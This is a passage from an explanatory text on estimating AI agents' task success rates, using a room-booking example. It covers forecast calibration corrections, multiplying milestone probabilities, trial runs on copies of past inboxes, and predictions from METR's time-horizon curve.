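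If *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 0.7, a forecast of 80%, which has a logit of 1.39, gets a corrected logit of −0.5 + 0.7 × 1.39 = 0.47, or about 62%. The same correction turns 95% into 83%, 50% into 38% and 20% into 19%. Very low forecasts rise slightly (5% becomes 7%, for example) because multiplying by *b* raises their logits by more than adding *a* lowers them.

For the expert who said 80% ten times and saw six successes, answering 62% would have lowered the Brier score from 0.28 to 0.24, removing nearly all of the calibration error. However, ten outcomes are too few to establish that the correction is right, since six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A cautious organiser would therefore apply only part of the correction. Fitting the line to older forecasts and checking it on newer ones also helps, because any correction looks good on the data used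 to fit it.

A correction for AI forecasts also goes out of date quickly as agents improve. On METR's curve, the logit of an agent's success rate on a given task rises by β × ln 2 each time its time horizon doubles, which is about 0.6 with the typical β of 0.86. If the experts keep judging agents by their experience with an older model, a single doubling would turn an *a* of −0.5 into +0.1. At METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days, a panel that was too optimistic in January could be slightly too pessimistic by the middle of May.

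The correction can also make estimates worse when the experts do keep up. Suppose they have tried the new agent and rightly expect it to succeed on 85% of inboxes. The old correction would reduce their estimate to 67%, adding an error of 18 points. The organiser therefore has to record which model each past forecast was about and recheck the correction whenever a new model arrives, which leaves few relevant outcomes at any time. Corrections may also not transfer between kinds of task. In the same year, AI Digest's respondents forecast scores that were too low for security puzzles and too high for software repair, so a correction based on one would have made forecasts for the other worse.

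### Splitting the task into milestones

An organiser can ask for a separate estimate for each step of a job. For the room bookings, the panel might give the agent a 90% chance of reading all the requests correctly, then a 70% chance of finding the clashes, a 50% chance of turning down the right person and a 90% chance of entering everything properly. Each figure assumes that the agent has completed the earlier steps, so multiplying them gives a 28% chance of completing the whole job.

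Testing each part of a task separately can reveal where experts disagree, and it is particularly useful for measuring rare successes. Suppose an agent completes each half of a task 5% of the time, and so completes the whole task once in 400 runs. A hundred complete runs would probably include no successes. For about the same cost, the organiser could run each half a hundred times, starting the second half from work that had passed the first, and see about five successes in each. Multiplying the two success rates would give an estimate for the whole task that is typically off by 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the complete runs.

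However, multiplying milestones tends to underestimate success, as the tests by Højmark and colleagues showed, because the milestones describe one route and agents find others. For example, an agent that misses a clash may still recover when the booking page rejects the second reservation. If this happens for half of the missed clashes, the chance of getting past the clashes is 85% instead of 70%, and the product rises from 28% to 34%. A vague request makes the underestimate worse, since the organiser has to prescribe a route that the manager left open.

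A run can also pass a milestone with poor work. In the test where the agent succeeded least often, only seven of a hundred runs passed the first milestone, and their work was poor. Continuing from those runs gave an estimated success rate of 0.1%, when the true rate was 1%. Starting the second part from a human-written solution gave an estimate of 4.3%.

Experts also introduce error when they supply the probabilities. If each of the four figures for the room bookings is 10% too high, their product is 46% too high. Leaving out routes biases the estimate in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

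Højmark and colleagues also tested a method in which an expert helps the agent. At each step, the model proposes several actions in order of probability, and the expert picks the first that would make progress. If the expert picks the *i*th action, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). This halves the estimate even at steps where the model's first choice is fine, so an agent that needed no help over ten easy steps would get an estimated success rate of about 0.1%. The estimates bore little relation to the agents' real success rates. The experiments used GPT-4o and an older model, but the halving comes from the formula and would remain with better models.

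### Running the agent, or predicting from features of the task

If the agent exists, the organiser can test it on inboxes from past weeks, as long as the test runs on a copy of the mail system so that no mail reaches anyone. Each of these inboxes comes with a calendar that the manager accepted at the time, though it may not be the only good one.

Ten runs on ten different inboxes give a success rate with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. This estimate is roughly as accurate as that of the large panel in the earlier example, whose members shared many of their errors. If checking each calendar takes the manager ten minutes, the trial takes her less than two hours, whereas the OECD offered some experts EUR 800 for a single survey. The inboxes should differ because ten runs on the same one would measure only how well the agent handles that week.

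When a trial is impossible, an estimate can start from measured features of the task. The bookings would take a temp two hours, and on METR's curve an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours has about a 69% chance of completing a typical task of that length. The request would probably score about 5 for messiness, compared with an average of 3.2 in METR's collection. Each extra point of messiness lowers the chance of success by 8 percentage points, so the estimate falls to about 54%.

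Such a prediction is consistent and easy to check, but it can be badly wrong for a particular task. METR's relationship comes from technical tasks and older models. The result also depends heavily on how the agent uses the booking system. If the agent has to read the screen and click, and its horizon there is 60 times shorter, the curve gives about 6% before any reduction for messiness. An expert who knows that the booking page has no text interface can make a larger correction than any refinement of the formula.

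The organiser can combine the panel's estimate with the trial results. If the panel's mean of 24% is typically off by 16 points, it contains about as much information as seven runs. Suppose the agent then succeeds on six of ten past inboxes. Counting the panel as seven runs with a 24% success rate gives a combined estimate of (7 × 0.24 + 6) / 17, or 45%. After another 40 runs with the same 60% success rate as the first ten, the estimate would be 56%, and the panel would have little effect on it.
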